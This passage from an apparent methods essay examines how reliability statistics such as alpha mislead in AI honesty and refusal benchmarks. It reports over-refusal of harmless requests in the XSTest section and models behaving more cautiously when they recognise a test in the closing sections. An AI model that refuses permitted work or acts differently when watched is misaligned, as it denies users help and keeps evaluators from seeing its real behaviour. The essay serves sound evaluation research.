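| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

A single erratic model could produce the same table as the two stable ones. If half of its runs included a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that cut its chance of an honest answer from 0.9 to 0.1, alpha would again be 0.95. High internal consistency across runs of one model would therefore be a reason not to rely on its honesty, because it would mean the model is honest in some runs and dishonest in others.

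Real pools probably look more like the two stable models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that questionnaire profiles were much more similar between repeated runs of one model than between runs of different models. So when a table mixes several runs from each of many models, most of the consistency probably comes from differences between models.

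### Personas as respondents

Persona studies create variation by telling one model to be many different people. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in answers such instructions explain. The study gave seven models descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or no description, and had them fill in a 12-item symptom questionnaire in 3,473 separate conversations.

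The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores and the choice of model for 0.3%. Another 6.8% was variation between runs under identical conditions. Alpha computed from these conversations would therefore reflect almost entirely the effect of the instructions.

The models' behaviour without a persona was also hard to predict from their questionnaire answers. Without a persona, the models gave themselves an average of 14.7 out of 36, not far below the 18.5 for the moderate persona. But all seven models also wrote short narratives about a working day, which three of the models rated without seeing the persona instructions. Those ratings averaged 2.2 without a persona and 15.6 with the moderate one.

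*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5-mini. The persona predicted a large part of the answers, little variation remained, and answers to different questions varied together along relatively few dimensions. If an evaluator told one model to play honest and dishonest characters, a high alpha on an honesty battery would be good evidence that the model can follow such instructions consistently, but very little evidence of how honest it is when nobody assigns it a character.

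### A factor between models need not exist within one

Psychologists have long argued about whether a factor that explains differences between people also describes anything inside each person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), say that it need not. An item response theory model might assign people at a certain level of intelligence a 70% chance of passing an item. This could mean that each of them has a 70% chance, or that 70% of them would always pass and the rest would always fail. The usual data, with one answer from each person, fit both readings equally well.

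To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the same person the same question many times and erase the person's memory in between. Borsboom and his co-authors treat this as impossible, as it is for people. But a language model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an evaluator can repeat the question in fresh conversations and observe the 0.9 in the example directly.

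Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three kinds of construct by how they relate to a single individual. A construct is locally homogeneous if each individual varies over time along the same dimension on which individuals differ from one another. It is locally heterogeneous if individuals vary along different dimensions. It is locally irrelevant if the trait is so stable that one individual's repeated answers are almost independent, as in the one-model example. A locally irrelevant trait can still explain why two individuals score differently.

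In 2004, Peter Molenaar used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics, to set out the conditions for drawing conclusions about variation within individuals from differences between them, or the reverse. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates these conditions for normally distributed processes. Each individual's process must be stable over time, with a constant average and no trends or cycles, and every individual must follow the same statistical model. If either condition fails, the structure of differences between individuals has no lawful relation to the structure of variation within them.

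Fresh runs of a model with fixed weights and settings should meet the condition of stability over time. The requirement that all respondents follow the same statistical model is much harder to meet. Models with honesty rates of 0.9 and 0.1 do not meet it, and neither would any pool of models different enough to be worth comparing.

A factor model can fit the differences between individuals well even if the same factors don't exist within each individual. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each individual had a different structure, one with a single factor, another with two, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals very well.

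Suppose one factor separates models with heavy safety training from those with light safety training on both weapons and malware requests. A system prompt that describes the user as a security researcher might make one of those models more willing to help with malware but not with weapons. The factor would correctly describe how the models differ from one another, but an evaluator who used it to predict the prompt's effect would be wrong.

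A relation that holds across individuals can reverse within one individual. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because they are better typists, but any one person makes more errors when forced to type faster. Refusal could easily work the same way. Better-trained models might refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, while an instruction to be more cautious would make any one model refuse more of both.

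Comparisons between models can still help us understand a single model. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely from differences between people. They argue that a theory can connect differences between people to processes within a person if it is precise enough to make predictions about both. Some critics also reject the idea of a cause that operates only between individuals. One of them, Weinberger, holds that a latent variable must act within individuals to be a cause at all, according to the reply *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015). Either way, a claim about what happens inside one model needs evidence from that model, such as the effect of changing its instructions or training.

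### Four hundred runs of a GPT model

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024), an early study of language models, compared 401 runs from each of three GPT models with 365 people, which raises the question of what counts as a respondent. The researchers used two personality questionnaires, the HEXACO-60, whose 60 items cover six traits including honesty-humility, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, whose 42 items cover traits such as sadistic cruelty. They put all the items into a single prompt and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

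They found no usable factor structure in any of the models:

| Respondents | Usable rows | HEXACO-60 | Dark Side of Humanity Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 365 | Mediocre fit to the expected six factors, but a plausible structure | Suitable for factor analysis |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 399 | Impossible estimates, with factors correlating above 1 | Too little shared variance to analyse |
| GPT-4 | 387 | No solution | Too little shared variance to analyse |
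| GPT-4 Turbo | 401 | Some items had no variation at all | Some items had no variation at all |

When Peereboom and colleagues derived the factors from the data instead, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever trait they were about. They then did 401 more runs at each of ten fixed temperatures, but didn't find a sensible structure there either.

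A reader who saw only the average scores might have been alarmed that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but would not have seen that its scores on all four dark traits also correlated positively with honesty-humility, at about 0.41. In people, these correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57.

Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure these traits in language models and that the traits may not exist in them. The second conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a model resembles a population from which each run draws a new member. If a model is more like one individual, 400 runs are like the same person taking the questionnaire 400 times, and a perfectly stable trait wouldn't vary between runs, so factor analysis couldn't detect it. They acknowledge this and note that no instrument can be validated on a single individual.

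They reply that even an individual's scores should keep the expected negative correlations between honesty and the dark traits. The one-model example suggests otherwise, since independent answers from a stable respondent have an expected correlation of 0 between any two traits. GPT-4 Turbo's correlations of −0.02 to −0.13 are roughly what a stable individual would produce. A stable individual would not produce GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation of 0.41, so something other than noise must have made that model's answers vary together.

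All three models are now long out of date, but the question of whether a model is an individual or a population still matters. For a safety score, the answer depends on what the reader wants to compare. When a developer is choosing between models, each model is one individual. To study how one model behaves across thousands of deployments, an evaluator treats the deployments as the population, and the rows represent them only if the system prompts and users vary realistically.

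### The pool of models can change the answer

When each row of the data is a model, the correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared two capability benchmarks, MATH (mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). Scores on the two correlated at −0.64 among 188 well-known models, but at about +0.50 among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard.

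Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. Larger models generally do better on both benchmarks, so a pool with a wide range of sizes shows a positive correlation. Size doesn't fully explain the reversal, because controlling for it within the 188 models barely changed the negative correlation. They conclude that the number of dimensions a benchmark measures depends on both the benchmark and the model population, and should be recomputed as models change.

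Pools can also become more uniform over time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the average correlation between pairs of AI agents rose from 0.43 among earlier submissions to 0.55 among later ones. Adding one early agent to the later group increased the estimated number of dimensions in 86% of resampling trials. Part of the narrowing was a ceiling effect, since it disappeared on tasks whose variance had stayed about the same.

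### Models with shared ancestry

Language models are rarely independent draws from any population. Many are fine-tuned from the same base weights, some are trained on the outputs of another model (distillation), and nearly all are trained on overlapping text from the web.

Near-copies can change alpha a lot. In the earlier invented table of six models, alpha is 0.58. Suppose the developer of model D releases three more versions that give the same answers as D on all four items. With nine rows in the table, alpha drops to 0.21. If the developer of model A did this instead, alpha would rise to 0.76. The items and the six original models are the same in all three cases, but the formula for alpha gives each near-copy as much weight as an independent model.

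#### How alike are related models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

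On the Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for a shared developer. Grouping models by company will therefore miss some of the dependence between them.

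It can also miss relationships that nobody has disclosed. Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Other studies report high correlations between models on quite different tasks. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), rankings of business ventures by variants of GPT-5 correlated at 0.80 to 0.97. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average, even though three different companies built them. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

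These figures overstate the problem for alpha, because much of the agreement comes from questions that are hard for every model. Alpha uses covariances between items, and computing these subtracts each item's average, which removes the difficulty that all models share. Only the extra similarity between related models remains.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a statistical model that separates these parts. If siblings correlate at $\rho_w$ and unrelated models at $\rho_b$, the correlation between siblings after removing what all models share is

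$$\rho = \frac{\rho_w - \rho_b}{1 - \rho_b}$$

In one family of fine-tuned Qwen models, they found a correlation of 0.90 across all items. If unrelated models correlate at 0.5, a value they use for illustration, the sibling correlation is 0.8 after accounting for that baseline.

An evaluator can't assume that figure holds for another battery. Models in the same Qwen family correlated at only 0.46 on a composite score that gave equal weight to a knowledge test and a mathematics test. The mathematics test had only 9% of the items but contributed 91% of the composite's sampling variance, and the models agreed much less on it than on the knowledge test.

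Models can be correlated even when their individual answers are independent. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) treats fresh answers to any one prompt as independent, and attributes the correlation between models to which prompts are hard for each model. Running each sibling model more times will therefore give better estimates of how it behaves, but won't make the siblings any less related.

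### Effective sample size

The design effect, which the previous section applied to related prompts, also applies to related models. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. For 24 models in six families of four, where models in the same family correlate at $\rho$ = 0.8 on each item, the effective sample size is 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 7.1. For a correlation between two items, it depends on how similar models in the same family are on both items. If the items are otherwise unrelated, $\rho^2$ replaces $\rho$, and the effective sample size is about 8.2. A correlation would then have to reach about 0.7 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, compared with 0.4 for 24 independent models.

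The effective number of respondents depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages, and their votes on each package carried about as much information as 1.6 independent votes. Yang and Chen estimate that when a developer picks the best of 27 related variants, luck can raise the result as much as it would with 5 to 19 independent tries. Neither number measures how many respondents a table of safety scores contains.

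#### Many items and few models

Adding prompts doesn't make up for a shortage of models. With 24 models, the scores on 400 items can vary along at most 23 dimensions, however many dispositions the prompts involve. Even if all 400 items were unrelated and the models independent, about 4,000 of the 79,800 pairs of items would correlate above 0.4 or below −0.4 by chance, and an analyst who searched those correlations for clusters would find some.

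Alpha averages over all the pairs, so it is steadier than any single correlation, but it is still uncertain with few models. The standard 95% interval, which assumes equal loadings and normally distributed scores, gives these ranges for a battery of several hundred items:

| Independent models | Range if observed alpha is 0.70 | Range if observed alpha is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
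| 24 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The row for eight models is a rough guide to what 24 closely related ones can support. By Nunnally's standards, an observed 0.90 from such a pool is consistent with anything from a score suitable only for early-stage research to one precise enough for important decisions.

### Analysing related models

Counting repeated runs as extra respondents is the easiest mistake to avoid. If an evaluator runs 24 models 30 times each and treats the 720 rows as independent, the interval around an alpha of 0.90 shrinks to between 0.89 and 0.91. The evaluator still has only 24 models, so the interval should be at least as wide as the one in the table. Giving each model one row, with its average score on each item, solves this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026)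 includes a check of this kind.

Averaging also removes much of the randomness in individual answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice. The two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. For another 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' averages correlated at 0.915 between the two.

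Averaging reduces noise, so it raises alpha. In the two-model example, averaging 20 runs of each model would raise alpha from 0.95 to above 0.99. A report should therefore give the number of runs averaged in each row, and state separately how much each model's answers vary between runs.

When some models are related, the evaluator can recompute alpha leaving out one developer at a time. In the nine-row table with four copies of model D, leaving out D's developer raises alpha from 0.21 to 0.80. Giving every family the same total weight instead brings alpha back to 0.58. Neither 0.58 nor 0.80 is correct for all purposes, but a reader should know that alpha depends so heavily on one developer.

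The evaluator can estimate a confidence interval for alpha by resampling whole developers, as with families of related prompts, and recomputing alpha for each sample. With only six or eight developers, the interval will be crude, for the same reason that five scenarios are too few to estimate how much scenarios differ.

A useful test of a factor is whether it reappears when the pool of models is split in half. Sha and Zhao did this for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with results from 153 models. Eight components exceeded what shuffled data would produce, but when they split the models at random, only the first clearly reappeared in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.86. The average was 0.69 for the second component and below 0.5 for the rest. A random split puts related models in both halves, which makes replication easier. Keeping all of a developer's models in the same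 half would be a stricter test.

These methods work only if the evaluator knows which models are related. Where developers don't disclose this, item-level answers can help. If two models with ordinary totals fail almost exactly the same prompts, as the Google and Writer models did, the evaluator can treat them as one family regardless of their names.

Finding more independent models is harder. Few companies train large models from scratch, so an evaluator who wants 200 respondents will have to include older, smaller and less carefully trained models. These would widen the range of honesty or refusal scores and probably raise alpha, but alpha would then describe a much more varied population than the few leading models a buyer is likely to choose between.

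## Can items agree for reasons other than honesty or refusal?

Items may still correlate because of a common cause other than the intended disposition, even after an evaluator has removed near-duplicate prompts, asked every item in a fresh conversation and found many unrelated models to test. For example, a model that tends to refuse whatever it is asked will pass every item in a battery of harmful requests. The resulting correlations are real and reappear with new prompts and new models, so a larger sample won't expose the cause. A Q3 check won't expose it either, because an IRT model will treat the common cause as the underlying variable.

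### Response bias in 56 models

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content, which is a form of response bias. Psychologists guard against it with reverse-keyed items, which people who have the trait should disagree with. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

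In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used this contrast to find out why language models differ on such tests. They gave 29 instruments to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Five instruments were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, some through questionnaires and some through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A lottery item is reverse-keyed if the risky option is labelled A instead of B. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people on the personality questionnaire and 1,507 on the risk instruments.

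They split each answer into a trait, a bias and noise:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is 1 for an ordinary (forward) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would average 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between the two averages is 1, so the trait is one point above the midpoint. The mean of the two averages is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.5.

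Apart from noise, a respondent's forward average is $\theta_i + b_i$ and the reverse average is $2m - \theta_i + b_i$. Bias moves both in the same direction and the trait moves them in opposite directions, so across respondents

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_{\text{forward}}, \bar R_{\text{reverse}}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

This covariance is positive if respondents differ more in bias than in the trait, and negative if they differ more in the trait. If the two averages have equal variances and their correlation is $\rho$, the bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents.

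| Personality scales | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reverse averages | −0.82 to −0.69 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Share of variation between respondents due to bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

Five of the models gave the same answer to every personality item, but the correlations stayed between 0.55 and 0.74 when these models were excluded. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open-weight ones.

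The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so bias may not make up most of any one model's answer. If developers train their models towards similar personalities, the trait will vary little and even a modest bias will account for most of the variation. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical proprietary model was about as biased as the typical person. The 56 models include several sizes from the same families, so the confidence intervals, which are calculated as if the models were independent, are probably too narrow.

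### Why a balanced battery can have a lower alpha

Meyer and colleagues also found that models looked less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, this share correlated at −0.95 with the mean inter-item correlation, compared with −0.41 for people. The models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments, the mean inter-item correlation was near zero, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one task. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the order of the answer options or let the models see their earlier answers.

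Suppose that in a ten-item battery, the trait contributes 0.1 to each item's variance, bias contributes 0.5 and noise contributes 0.4. After the evaluator flips the scores of the reverse-keyed items, two items with the same keying correlate at 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6, and two with opposite keying correlate at 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha | Share of total-score variance due to the trait |
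|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 71% |

The balanced battery measures the trait far better than the others, even though its alpha is far lower. Bias pushes the scores on oppositely keyed items apart, which lowers alpha, but it cancels out when the evaluator adds the scores. Meyer and colleagues therefore go too far when they take near-zero consistency on balanced instruments as a sign that reliability has vanished. Their sign test doesn't have this problem and supports the main conclusion without relying on alpha. The evaluator can instead compute alpha from pairs of oppositely keyed items, as with the paired yes-or-no questions in the section on dependent answers. Here that gives 0.71, the same as the trait's share of the variance.

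None of the 29 instruments was a safety suite. Some of the personality items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model, and choosing a number on a scale is quite different from answering a request for malware. The study is a good reason to look for response bias in safety batteries, but it doesn't show how much they contain.

### Refusing harmful requests or refusing everything

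A suite that contains only harmful requests has no reverse-keyed items. A model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones gets the same score as a model that refuses everything, and adding more harmful prompts won't change that. To tell the two models apart, the suite needs harmless requests that look harmful.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 such requests, including questions about how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program. They then changed as few words as possible to create 200 harmful counterparts, such as killing a person. They tested three models, all now old, and graded the answers by hand. The table gives their rates of full refusal, with an invented model in the last row:

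| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Refuses everything (invented) | 100% | 100% | about 0 | −2.8 |

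On the harmful requests alone, the invented model comes first. Llama 2 with its original system prompt comes second, even though it refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Llama 2 without a system prompt ties with GPT-4, even though it refused twice as many harmless requests as GPT-4 did.

The last two columns apply signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the willingness to give one of the answers. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, then

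$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. A lower $c$, the criterion, means more willingness to refuse. (The values in the table include a standard small correction for rates of exactly 0 or 100%.) Rearranging the formulas gives a sign test for refusal:

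$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(z(H), z(F)\big) = \mathrm{Var}(c) - \tfrac{1}{4}\mathrm{Var}(d')$$

If models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, they differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart. Researchers can therefore use correlations between scores on refusal and over-refusal suites to help judge which of these differences a refusal score reflects.

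Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated willingness to refuse (the criterion) and discriminability ($d'$) for 13 models under a range of system prompts. The models differed greatly on both, so a ranking based only on harmful requests would mix the two. The system prompts mainly changed willingness to refuse. The average criterion was 0.55 under instructions to answer directly and 0.30 under instructions to refuse, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. Adding explicit rules and a fallback for doubtful cases made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve $d'$.

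A developer could therefore raise a model's score on a harmful-only suite by changing its system prompt, without making it any better at recognising harm. But Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, and tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their automated labels matched a human rater's on just 69% of the responses checked.

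Harmless items don't help if the scoring formula ignores them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer only 0.5.

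The harmless items also have to be prompts that a model might refuse. Nearly every model will answer a request for a bread recipe, so that item would not measure excessive refusal. XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words, and Röttger and colleagues attribute most false refusals to models overreacting to these words. Matched pairs share much of their wording, so a model that reacts only to the words will fail one prompt in each pair.

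### Honesty items with different right answers

An honesty battery needs balance in more than one direction. If the honest answer is always "no", a model can pass by saying "no" to everything. If every item asks about something the model did wrong, a model that confesses to everything will look honest. Four versions of one question cover these cases:

| Question | What the model did | Honest answer | Kind of answer |
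|---|---|---|---|
| Did you run the test? | Skipped it | No | Admission |
| Did you run the test? | Ran it | Yes | Denial of fault |
| Did you skip the test? | Skipped it | Yes | Admission |
| Did you skip the test? | Ran it | No | Denial of fault |

A model that always says "yes", always says "no", always confesses or always denies fault gets exactly two of the four items right. Only a model whose answers depend on what it did gets all four right. The evaluator should score the four as one family, for the reasons given in the section on dependent answers. Items that test whether a model stands up to a user likewise need some cases in which the user is right.

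Models sometimes confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each of four traits, such as promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5%. Each trait had only 40 questions, and some confessions to one trait, inventing citations, may have been true because ordinary models sometimes do this. Still, on a battery where admission was always the honest answer, this habit would have raised Llama's honesty score.

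The evidence on "yes" and "no" is harder to interpret. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. When the English questions offered two neutral options, GPT-4o chose the second 1,265 times out of 3,394. When Braun reworded them as yes-or-no questions, with "no" standing for the second option, GPT-4o answered "no" 2,145 times. The other four models also shifted toward "no".

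Braun's counts fit a tendency to reject whatever answer the question proposes better than they fit his own conclusion, that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. He cites the fact that GPT-4o still said "no" 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed, which is more than 1,265. But "no" in that version stood for the first option, which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times in the neutral form. All five models said "no" less often in that version than their neutral answers would predict. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. An honesty battery could separate the two tendencies by adding questions such as "Is it false that you ran the test?"

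### General capability

Balancing a battery cancels a bias that raises scores on one kind of item and lowers them on the other, but it can't cancel a cause that raises scores on both. For example, a more capable model may be better at recognizing that one request is dangerous and that its counterpart is harmless, and so have a higher $d'$ without any stronger disposition to avoid harm.

If two items each correlate at 0.7 with capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other. Twenty such items would have an alpha of 0.95. The alignment factor discussed earlier, which correlated at 0.72 with capability, could partly have this origin. An evaluator who has a measure of capability $g$ can estimate what two items share beyond it with a partial correlation:

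$$r_{ij \cdot g} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{ig}\,r_{jg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ig}^2)(1 - r_{jg}^2)}}$$

For example, two items that correlate at 0.54 with each other and at 0.6 with capability have a partial correlation of 0.28 after controlling for capability. This adjustment can remove too little of the correlation if the capability measure is poor, or too much if, for instance, the developers of the most capable models also do the most honesty training.

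Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, brought this problem to wide attention. They computed a capability score for 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests, then correlated it with safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
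| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge are likely to track capability and benchmarks of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. Two parts of the same benchmark can differ in how they correlate with capability. On BBQ, a test of social bias, scores on questions with enough information to answer correlated with capability at 0.77, and scores on deliberately ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37.

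Later studies have found no consistent relation between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

The relation between capability and safety scores also depends on the metric and the pool of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested. Among 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation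 was −0.16 after the researchers expanded the pool to 40. Evaluators therefore have to check for capability effects in the battery and models they are using.

Items can also agree because some models lack capability. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. A model that tries to help and fails looks as safe as one that refuses, so the items could correlate only because some models are too weak to complete any of them.

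Adjusting for capability does not remove other common causes of agreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that, among 19 models, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after this adjustment. The researchers treat this as evidence that both tests measure harmful compliance. A general willingness to refuse could also explain much of the correlation, because refusing improves a model's score on both tests.

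### Recognising the theme of a test

Models may also answer items consistently because they recognise what the items are about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared two ways of profiling eight open-weight models. They had the models rate themselves on standard questionnaires. They also measured how likely each model was to answer real users' questions with replies that earlier research had linked to particular values or personality traits.

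On the 44-item personality questionnaire, the trait each item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variance in a model's item scores, compared with about 9% expected by chance. When the scores were based on the likelihoods of replies to users, the intended trait explained no more variance than expected by chance. The models were also much better at identifying the intended trait or value from a questionnaire item than from a reply to a user.

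This contrast alone doesn't show that recognition caused the consistency. The likelihood score adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a reply, so longer replies tend to score lower whatever they express, which could hide some real structure. Song and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by rewriting the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious, such as replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variance explained by the trait fell in all eight models, and overall from 49% to 24%. On a 40-item values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

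Rewriting an item can also make it a worse measure of the trait, so recognition may not explain the whole drop on the personality questionnaire. The study measured consistency within each model, but theme recognition would raise alpha only if some models adjusted their answers to the theme more than others did.

Models can steer their scores on a questionnaire. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, asked 21 models to match questionnaire items to the traits they measure, and most did so almost perfectly. When told to produce a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by an average of only 0.10 points. These experiments don't show that models steer their scores when nobody asks them to.

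A safety test can reasonably depend on a model recognising a theme, since a model has to recognise that a request concerns a weapon before it can refuse for that reason. This becomes a problem when the test contains cues that real requests lack. If every honesty item includes words such as "truthful" or "deceive", models with a trained response to those words will pass consistently, and an evaluator will learn little about how they behave when a user asks for a misleading sales pitch in ordinary language. An evaluator could measure how much the cues contribute to agreement between items by rewriting the items without them, as Song and colleagues did, and comparing the correlations.

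### Recognising a test

A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose every model would answer honestly 75% of the time in ordinary use, but half of them recognise the battery as a test and raise their rate to 95%. Any two items would then correlate at about 0.08, and 100 items would have an alpha of 0.89. The score would reliably separate the two groups, although all the models are equally honest in ordinary use.

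Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether 37 open-weight models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and 24 did better than chance. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Some of this skill came from recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best model's figure fell to 62%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of all six models examined, although that information may not affect a model's behaviour.

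Nayan and colleagues tested whether framing changes behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The effects varied a great deal between models, and this variation would create correlations between items.

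Nayan and colleagues interpret benchmark scores as upper bounds on how safely models behave in use. Models complied less under the grader framing, which fits that reading, but they also complied less when told that the situation was real. Both framings may simply have made the models more cautious. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in the leading systems.

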